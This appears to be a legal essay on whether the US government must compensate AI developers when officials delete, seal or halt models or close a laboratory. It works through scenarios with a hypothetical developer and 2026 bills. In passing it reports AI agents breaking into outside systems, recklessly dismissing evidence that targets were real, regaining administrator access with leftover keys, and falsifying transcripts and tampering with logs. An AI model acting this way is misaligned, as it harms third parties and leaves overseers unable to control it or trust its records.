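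Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic needed weeks to reach these conclusions, even though it had made the models and held all the records. Officials deciding whether to delete a model in an emergency would have much less information.

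### Deletion as a remedy for wrongdoing

The federal government has already made companies delete AI models without paying for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019 in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data (quoted in Wilf-Townsend 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*).

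In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The agency alleged that the company had promised not to apply facial recognition to people's photos unless they opted in, but had switched it on automatically for most users and used their photos to develop technology it sold to businesses. Everalbum agreed to delete any facial recognition models it developed with users' photos. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception." The FTC later proposed a similar requirement for the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

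These orders are poor precedents for deleting a lawfully built model. The FTC was taking away something the company should not have been able to build, and Everalbum had accepted the terms. No court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote.

Wilf-Townsend mainly objects that the remedy can be wildly disproportionate. Under the FTC's wording, a company would have to delete a model trained on an enormous dataset even if only a few files were unlawful and they added nothing to the model's value. FTC officials have compared deletion to disgorgement, but disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up only the gains that the wrongdoing caused. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

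A company that lost a valuable model over a few files would probably do better to contest the order as disproportionate than to argue that most of its loss had nothing to do with any wrongdoing and that the government should pay for that part. Courts have long let governments confiscate property over unlawful conduct without paying, as in the case of Mrs Bennis's car.

The FTC may now be less inclined to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", Law360 reported. The same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that included no financial penalty. OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the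 photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but OkCupid had shared the photos in breach of its own privacy policy, so Clarifai's right to the models was doubtful from the start.

### An invented developer

Ferrier is a hypothetical developer that has broken no law. It spent $1.5 billion training its main model, which brings in $4 billion a year and costs $2 billion a year to run. Ferrier expects to replace the model in 18 months, so the model should earn another $3 billion after running costs. Of the 24 copies of the model's weights, 22 serve customers and two are backups, one of which is offline. Ferrier has never published the weights. It also sells an older, less profitable model.

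Compensation depends on what a buyer would pay for the model, not on what Ferrier spent. Suppose a buyer with Ferrier's data and code could retrain the model in six months for $1.5 billion, but would lose $1 billion in earnings while waiting. The buyer would then pay no more than about $2.5 billion for the existing weights, which is roughly the most Ferrier could claim.

In each scenario, a federal statute authorises what the officials do but doesn't provide for payment, so Ferrier sues in the Court of Federal Claims.

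### Scenario 1: foreign intruders are copying the weights

A foreign intelligence service has broken into Ferrier's network and is copying the weights. The file is two terabytes and the intruders' connection carries one gigabit a second, so the full copy will take about four and a half hours. Officials wipe the weights three hours after the copying starts.

The government would compare this to *Caltex*, in which the army blew up oil terminals to keep them from the Japanese. The comparison works while the intruders' copy is incomplete, because an incomplete model probably wouldn't run. After four and a half hours the intruders have the whole model, and the comparison fails because wiping Ferrier's copies can't take it away from them.

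Ferrier would reply that the oil companies were about to lose their terminals anyway, whereas a theft would have left Ferrier with a working model. The stolen copy might have helped a foreign competitor, but Ferrier could have kept most of its customers. The distinction is a good one and would interest Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch, who stressed inevitability in Baker's case. A lower court might still reject it, because *Caltex* did not require the government to prove that the terminals would have been lost anyway.

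Ferrier would also ask whether officials could have unplugged the network in time. If so, the deletion was unnecessary and the government should lose.

If they couldn't, the government would probably owe nothing for the 23 copies on the network. Those copies are worth very little as long as the offline backup survives, because Ferrier could restore its service from the backup, losing about $5.5 million in earnings for each day that took. Almost all of the $2.5 billion loss comes from deleting the last copy, whichever one that is. The intruders could not reach the offline backup, so if officials wiped that too, the government would probably have to pay for it.

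Without an offline backup, Ferrier would be in much the same position as the oil companies in Manila and would probably get no compensation. Developers therefore have a financial reason to keep one copy offline and out of intruders' reach.

### Scenario 2: the model is attacking outside systems

Agents running Ferrier's model are breaking into other companies' computers, and every attempt to shut them down has failed. Officials wipe all 24 copies.

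The government can plead both necessity and nuisance. The agents are already doing harm, so the emergency is as real as a fire. Nobody has a right to operate a machine that breaks into other people's computers, and Justice Scalia's example of the nuclear plant on an earthquake fault suggests that Ferrier can lose even if it didn't know about the danger. A court can order an owner to end a nuisance that the owner never intended, although Ferrier's lack of intent would help it in a criminal trial under the hacking laws, which punish deliberate break-ins.

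The developer's better argument is that officials can stop a model without deleting it, as OpenAI did. Justice Field would have spared the Kansas brewers' bottles and glasses for much the same reason. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure. The government could answer that anyone who stole the weights could run them without those safeguards.

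A court would therefore ask why the agents couldn't be stopped in another way. Wiping Ferrier's copies would not stop agents that had already copied the model onto strangers' computers, and if the agents were still on Ferrier's computers, someone could presumably cut the power. The government's case is most convincing where the agents keep regaining control. Something like this happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running a different model found keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to become administrators again. But that example shows that deleting one model may not end an attack.

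The government would probably owe nothing for deleting the copies that were running. Deleting the offline backup without paying would be much harder to justify, because that copy was not attacking anyone. That would change if the agents, or Ferrier's own staff, kept using the backup to restart the model and officials had no secure way to seal it.

Officials also have to act while the danger lasts. On 20 July, a week after the main intrusion at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so officials could have claimed an emergency that week. By August, the research model was in restricted storage, and an order to delete it would have been a precaution against a future attack.

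Both sides would need the agents' records to prove what happened, and those may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reported seeing attempts to manipulate these records but said they did not affect the logs its monitoring systems use. A judge would probably want an outside expert to confirm that before relying on the logs.

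### Scenario 3: tests show a dangerous capability

Government testers find that Ferrier's model can break into well-defended networks without human help. It has never done so outside a test. Officials order Ferrier to delete every copy.

This is much like Florida cutting down healthy citrus trees near infected ones. Florida had to pay because it couldn't convince the trial judge that the healthy trees were dangerous. That decision rested on Florida's constitution, but Ferrier could also cite *Yancey*, in which the Federal Circuit required payment for healthy turkeys under quarantine.

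It is hard to predict harm from test results. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real-world behaviour, and thought such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. Ferrier's lawyers would stress this and add that developers often run these tests with safeguards switched off.

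The government would reply that it does not have to wait for a disaster. Scalia accepted that new knowledge can turn a lawful use into a nuisance, and in *Rith Energy* the government could block a mine before it polluted the town's water. Strong evidence that Ferrier could not control its model, or keep criminals from using it, might persuade a court. Evidence only that the model can cause harm is weaker, because many lawful things can too.

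The government could also use an argument that Musser proposed in June 2026. He pointed out that officials can take property in an emergency without paying, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health. He thought those principles might justify some AI rules, such as requiring developers to share information about their safety tests. But he cautioned that only litigation could settle whether courts would accept the argument.

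Musser was writing about disclosure, which would cost Ferrier much less than deletion because a developer that reveals how it tests a model still has the model. The public-health argument would also work better for a limit on who can use the model than for deletion, since the government won *Rose Acre* partly because the company could still sell its eggs elsewhere.

Ferrier would probably win compensation, but perhaps much less than $2.5 billion. A buyer who had seen the test results would expect to spend money on safeguards and might worry about lawsuits.

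The result could change if Congress had outlawed models with this capability before Ferrier trained its own. If the ban was specific enough, then under the Federal Circuit's reasoning in the bump stock case, Ferrier would never have had a right to keep the model. Congress could also require a licence to operate powerful models and make every licence holder agree to delete a model that fails a test. Musser recommends a milder version for disclosure, in which regulators refuse to promise to keep a licence holder's information secret. He notes that scholars disagree about whether a government can make a company give up property rights in exchange for a licence.

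### Scenario 4: officials keep a copy for government use

Officials copy the weights for an intelligence agency, then wipe all 24 of Ferrier's copies. The agency uses the model to look for flaws in foreign networks.

Ferrier has its best claim in this scenario. The government has acquired a working model, much as it acquired raisins in *Horne* and the use of steamboats in *Russell*. The distinction in *Caltex* between destroying property and using it therefore supports Ferrier, and Merrill's theory would also require payment.

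The government would try to separate the copying from the deletion, arguing that it had to delete Ferrier's copies for public safety and owed only a fair price for using the weights it had copied. On that basis it might owe a few million dollars, the price of a licence for one more user, while Ferrier wants $2.5 billion.

Ferrier would argue that a model can't be too dangerous to exist if a government agency runs it every day. This is a good argument but not a conclusive one, because governments keep many weapons that they don't let companies have. If the model had been attacking other companies, as in Scenario 2, a court might treat the deletion separately from the copying and award only the licence fee. Otherwise Ferrier should recover close to the model's full value. The order of events also helps Ferrier, because the agency copied the model before the deletion. The Court of Claims made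 the government pay for the oil on Cebu because the army had taken it for use before destroying it.

The government would have a better case if it kept the copy only as evidence. *AmeriSource* let prosecutors hold an innocent company's medicines until they expired. But a need for evidence can't justify deleting Ferrier's copies, because prosecutors could use their own copy while Ferrier kept the others.

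The two sides would still have to agree on a price for something that companies rarely sell. Musser suggests that AI laws should provide a way to settle such claims outside federal court. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before they could sue. Arbitrators who understood the AI industry would probably value Ferrier's model better than a judge could, and courts would be less likely to strike down the statute for failing to provide a way to pay.

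### Scenario 5: officials seal the weights indefinitely

Officials encrypt every copy of the weights, keep the only key, and announce they will reconsider when testing methods improve. Nobody uses the model in the meantime.

The government would cite *Central Eureka*, in which gold mines stayed shut for almost 33 months without compensation, and *Tahoe-Sierra*, in which landowners could not build for 32 months. Ferrier's weights still exist, and officials may release them. The government could also point out that OpenAI locked away its own research model after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests sealing is a reasonable precaution.

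But land around Lake Tahoe was still valuable after 32 months, while Ferrier's model will be obsolete in 18. Each month under seal costs the company about $167 million. After six months Ferrier has lost a third of the model's remaining earnings, and after 14 months about 78%, close to the share the Yanceys lost on their turkeys. After 18 months the seal has cost Ferrier as much as deletion would have.

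A court would probably apply the *Penn Central* factors. Ferrier would want the judge to look only at the sealed model, while the government would want the judge to include the older model and the rest of the business. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the total-loss rule from *Lucas* covers property other than land, and Scalia's remark about goods that lose all their value would hurt Ferrier's case. I think the government would owe nothing for sealing the model for a few months after a serious incident. Ferrier would have a much better chance if the seal lasted for most of the model's commercial life and officials could not show that the danger continued.

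Who holds the key could also matter. If Ferrier keeps the encrypted weights and the key but may not use them, the order looks like the one that closed the gold mines. If officials take the only key, Ferrier can't even study its own model, and it could argue that they have physically taken the weights, as Walton County took the beaches by keeping their owners off them. The government would be safer if it split the key so that neither side could open the weights alone, let Ferrier do supervised research on the model, and scheduled a review of the order for well before the model becomes obsolete.

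## Shutting down an AI laboratory: emergency halt, pause and closure

An order to shut down an AI laboratory affects more than an order to delete or seal one of its models, because it also stops the other models, idles the chips and sends the staff home, whether or not they contributed to the danger.

### What a laboratory owns

Suppose Ferrier, the invented developer, also owns a data centre worth $500 million and 50,000 AI chips that would fetch $1.5 billion second-hand. It rents its offices. It has customer contracts, trade secrets about how it trains models, and a half-trained successor to its main model. Investors value the whole company at $20 billion.

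The chips can do other work, such as forecasting the weather for another company, and are dangerous only while they run a dangerous model. Once officials have sealed that model's weights, they have no reason to destroy the chips, just as Kansas had no reason to destroy a brewer's glasses. Under *TrinCo*, the government would have to justify each thing it destroyed or idled, so it would need separate evidence that Ferrier's older model is dangerous and that the half-trained one is.

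Some emergencies could justify temporarily shutting down an entire AI laboratory. If rogue agents have spread through the data centre and nobody knows which machines they control, engineers may have to turn them all off. But the justification for keeping a machine off ends once someone has checked it.

Contracts get much less protection than chips. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate for 1918, so a company with a contract to buy some of it cheaply received none. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. Ferrier's customers would therefore have no takings claim if the government closed the laboratory, however much they depended on it.

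The largest part of Ferrier's value may not be property. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), Justice Scalia wrote that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that "the activity of making a profit" is not. That case was about false advertising rather than takings, but the government would quote it. Suppose Ferrier could sell its chips and data centre for $2 billion and its models and training secrets for another $4 billion. The remaining $14 billion of its value comes mostly from models it has yet to train and from staff who are free to resign.

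Considering the assets separately helps Ferrier against a necessity defense, but it may not help under *Penn Central*, because the government will ask the judge to count everything the order did not affect.

### Who could order a shutdown

A president who ordered a shutdown without a statute authorising it would have to contend with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Justice Douglas, concurring, reasoned that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can provide the money. His argument is weaker for a shutdown that might cost the treasury nothing. The majority's simpler point, that the president cannot make law, applies to both seizures and shutdowns.

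Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that agencies would need new legislation to restrict AI development, although they think existing emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. The legal risks they set out to investigate include free speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection, but not takings. This omission matters less for the scheme they mainly discuss, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model, than for an order that stops a laboratory already in business. They do advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop models and when it begins, which a court deciding a takings claim would also want to know.

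The AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). So a state that wanted to close a laboratory now would probably have to persuade a judge that the laboratory was breaking an older law.

Proposals for an emergency power to stop AI date back to at least April 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that combined permits for advanced AI with emergency powers to halt its development. Musser notes that California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build shutdown tools. Members of Congress have made several proposals since the Hugging Face break-in, but none had become law by early December 2026.

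### What the 2026 bills would let officials stop

Representative Ted Lieu's bill came first, in July. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system capable of "catastrophic harm". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power as limited to certain emergencies.

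The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced the same day, has a much more detailed emergency section. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly, but would need a new finding each time. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

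An order could satisfy this section and still fall short of the necessity defence. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An order could therefore rest on a present risk of harm that is not itself imminent, while *TrinCo* requires an imminent danger. The bill also allows an order even when the developer could fix the problem by other means, while under *TrinCo* a reasonable alternative counts against the government.

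The section does not mention deleting weights. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. That protects developers from improvised shutdowns, but it could also leave them uncompensated if one happened anyway. Under *Darby*, officials who defied the bill's express prohibition would probably be acting without authority, which would defeat a takings claim. The bill would let the developer ask a court to block such an order but does not provide compensation.

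Section 8, which contains all these emergency powers, has no clause on compensation. It does preserve claims that the section itself violates the Constitution.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two newer proposals and finds that all three would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

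The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast capabilities grow or how much computing and other inputs go into new models. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the emergency power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Neither that release nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions compensation.

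Anthropic has circulated a draft that would let a judge in Washington decide whether to halt a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the judge could do so only over an imminent threat of roughly the scale in the FRONTIER Act. This would slow officials down, but it might save the government money later, because a judge's finding of imminent danger, made after hearing both sides, would be better evidence in a compensation suit than the Secretary's own statement.

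### Three orders against Ferrier

Ferrier's main model earns $5.5 million a day after running costs, and its older model earns $1 million. The company also pays $2 million a day in wages, rent and electricity for training, even when none takes place. The three orders below are alternatives. In each case a statute authorises the order but contains nothing about payment.

| Order | Dates | What stops | Loss per day | Total loss |
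|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency halt | 6 p.m. on 9 March to 6 p.m. on 12 March 2027 | Everything at Ferrier | $8.5 million | $25.5 million |
| Pause | 1 April to 30 September 2027 | Frontier training at every US company | $2 million | $366 million |
| Permanent closure | From 1 July 2027 | Everything at Ferrier alone | $6.5 million in earnings | $14 billion to $18 billion of the company's value |

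#### The 72-hour halt

On 9 March, officials learn that Ferrier's agents are probing a power company's network. They order Ferrier to stop running and training all its models for three days.

A court would probably apply *Penn Central*, and Ferrier would almost certainly lose, even if the government didn't prove an emergency. The halt costs Ferrier about 0.13% of its value. The Mississippi tanning salon and the gold mines closed for far longer and received no compensation.

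Ferrier's only promising argument is that officials took physical control. It can cite the Florida beach owners' case if marshals lock its staff out, and *Pewee Coal* if federal engineers run its systems. The government would then have to prove a real emergency, and the attempted break-in might well be one. But the government could avoid this argument by having Ferrier's own staff turn off the machines while officials watched.

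Under the FRONTIER Act, a court might never review such a short order. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and this one would end in three days. A compensation suit would be a poor substitute for review, since Ferrier could spend more on lawyers than it won.

#### The six-month pause

On 1 April the government bans every American company from training frontier models for the next six months. Nobody accuses Ferrier of anything, and it is still allowed to sell its existing models.

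The government would rely on *Central Eureka* and *Tahoe-Sierra*, which both involved much longer restrictions. The pause also leaves Ferrier's existing business alone, and it is much easier to defend as fair because it covers Ferrier's rivals too. If it postpones every American company's next model by six months, Ferrier's current model might stay competitive for six months longer and earn an extra $1 billion, more than the $366 million Ferrier spends on idle staff and equipment. Profits from Ferrier's next model would be delayed but not necessarily lost.

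Ferrier would reply that foreign developers will keep training, so its current model will lose customers anyway. Its chips are also losing value while they sit idle. These losses are real and a court could weigh them, but it probably wouldn't find them severe enough to require compensation.

The company's own staff may have weakened its case. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If a company's chief executive signed that statement, it would be awkward for the company to claim that a pause was unthinkable when it invested. But supporting tools for international pacing does not imply agreeing to stop while developers elsewhere continue.

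The government's main difficulty would be finding the legal authority for a general pause. An order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has to identify a particular developer and describe the risk from its models, so officials would need a separate finding for each company, including those whose training looked safe. The limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act fit a general pause much better, but that power might not be available for 18 months. If officials imposed a pause under the wrong statute, it might be illegal, and the authorised-acts rule might then also defeat Ferrier's claim for payment.

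The case would change if officials kept renewing the pause. After two or three years, Ferrier might have sold its chips and lost most of its researchers, and it would be hard to call the restriction temporary.

#### Closing Ferrier for good

On 1 July officials permanently close Ferrier after a series of security failures. Its competitors stay open. If Ferrier is allowed to sell its models and training secrets to another developer, it keeps about $6 billion of its $20 billion value, a loss of 70%. If officials also forbid that sale, it keeps only the $2 billion in chips and buildings, a loss of 90%.

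No case settles this. Mugler received no compensation for a loss of similar proportions, but Kansas had closed every brewery. Ferrier would cite *Armstrong* and point out that the gold mines closed only temporarily and in wartime.

The government's best recent precedent concerns TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app by name unless its Chinese owner sold it. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's claim that the law took its property, because a sale could avoid a total loss. It also rejected the argument that Congress had unconstitutionally punished a named company without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge.

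The government would be in a much safer legal position if it let Ferrier sell its models to a developer with better security. Allowing a sale makes sense if the danger came from careless management, but models that are themselves dangerous would be just as dangerous in a competitor's data centre. Officials who forbid the sale would need evidence that each model is itself dangerous, much as they would if they ordered its deletion.

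Even if Ferrier won, the amount would be hard to settle. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army took farmland where a family grew a special kind of corn for its cannery. The government paid for the land but not for the loss of the canning business, which the Supreme Court called "an unintended incident" of taking the land. Ferrier could argue that officials intended to end its business. That is a good distinction, and it might get Ferrier some payment for its goodwill, but probably not $14 billion for models that don't exist.

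The government could be confident of closing Ferrier permanently without paying only if it could show that Ferrier's operations were already unlawful and that no less drastic order would fix the problem. One badly contained test would not prove this, but a long record of ignored warnings might.

### Whether frontier training is already a public nuisance

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water in a river. If training powerful models is already a public nuisance, officials can stop it without paying compensation.

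Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 bear on this question, although neither is about compensation. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

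California's allegation is much closer to a traditional nuisance claim, because it concerns something that happened and a company that could have prevented it. It still doesn't fit easily, because breaking into one company's servers injures that company, and the state would have to explain what right the public as a whole had lost. That would be easier to show for an attack on a hospital network or the electricity grid. Proof that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly would support an order to run them more safely, but it wouldn't show that training a model is a nuisance, let alone that Ferrier's training is.

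The nonprofits ask for something closer to a ban, so they need more evidence. Courts usually require more than a possibility of harm before they stop a threatened nuisance. The executives' warnings are useful evidence because the companies can hardly dismiss them as ignorant, but a warning that AI could someday be catastrophic doesn't show that the next training run probably will be.

Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond land. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting the use of lead paint inside homes while knowing it was harmful. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. The California decision would help a state that could prove a developer knew its safeguards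 didn't work, but it would help little if the developer reasonably believed they did.

On the present evidence, frontier training in general is probably not a public nuisance, although running a particular model without adequate containment could be. Either lawsuit could change this. If a court ruled that existing law already prohibited a company's conduct, the government could cite that ruling against a later claim for compensation. A ruling based only on the word "unfair" in a general business statute would help the government less, because in the bump stock case the Federal Circuit looked for a specific prohibition.

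Regulation could also weaken the nuisance argument. Under California's Civil Code, nothing done under the express authority of a statute is a nuisance. A developer with federal approval under a law like the MONITOR Act would argue that the government had authorised the model it now calls unlawful. But California courts read the provision narrowly, and Congress could avoid the problem by stating that approval is no defence.

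### Licence conditions, payment or silence

Congress can reduce these disputes by settling the terms before companies invest. A statute could require a licence to train frontier models and list the findings that would let officials halt a model or close a laboratory. The Federal Circuit accepted a similar arrangement for banks in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994). The Comptroller of the Currency had declared a New York bank insolvent and put it into receivership. The court denied the owners compensation because they had chosen a business in which they knew officials could do this.

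AI lacks the long history of close supervision that banking had. Ferrier would also argue that the government can't make a company give up its right to compensation in order to do business. In *Horne*, Chief Justice Roberts refused to treat selling raisins as a privilege and distinguished *Monsanto* by writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that can break into a power company looks more like the pesticide. A condition tied to that kind of capability would have a good chance of being upheld, but a general promise to accept any future order without payment should not be.

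Licence conditions come too late for models that a company has already trained. But Ferrier replaces its main model every 18 months, so most of its valuable weights would soon be ones it had trained under the new rules. The same limitation would have been a serious drawback in the case of Virginia's cedars, which stood for decades.

A payment scheme would do more to encourage honesty. As with a farmer whose turkeys are sick, a developer that discovers its model attacking outside systems has a reason to hide the problem if reporting it means a large loss. Some executives will be tempted to keep quiet to avoid losing a $2.5 billion asset. The statute could require the government to pay developers that report promptly, but not those that hide incidents or break safety rules. Payment should be based on market value rather than training costs, because otherwise a company with a model that cost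 more to train than it is worth would have a financial reason to want a shutdown order.

The arbitration that Musser suggests could set the price. It would also help protect the statute, since the First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law for providing no way to pay. But an arbitrator can't award less than the Constitution requires, so a developer with a large enough claim would still go to court.

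Saying nothing about compensation is the easiest choice politically, and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act in effect does this. It is less risky for Congress than for a state. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court held that owners can still sue under the Tucker Act unless Congress clearly withdraws that right. A standing fund pays the judgments, so Congress does not have to vote for the money. The shutdown order would take effect at once, and a court would decide afterwards how much the government owes.

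A lawsuit over compensation could take a very long time. Rose Acre litigated for 17 years over its eggs, and the bump stock owners were still waiting more than seven years after the government told them to destroy their property. A laboratory that had to close might not last that long, even if its claim was valid. Officials would also have to decide whether to shut it down without knowing if the order would cost the public nothing or several billion dollars. Congress would do better to combine specific licence conditions with payment for developers that followed the rules and lost a model anyway.
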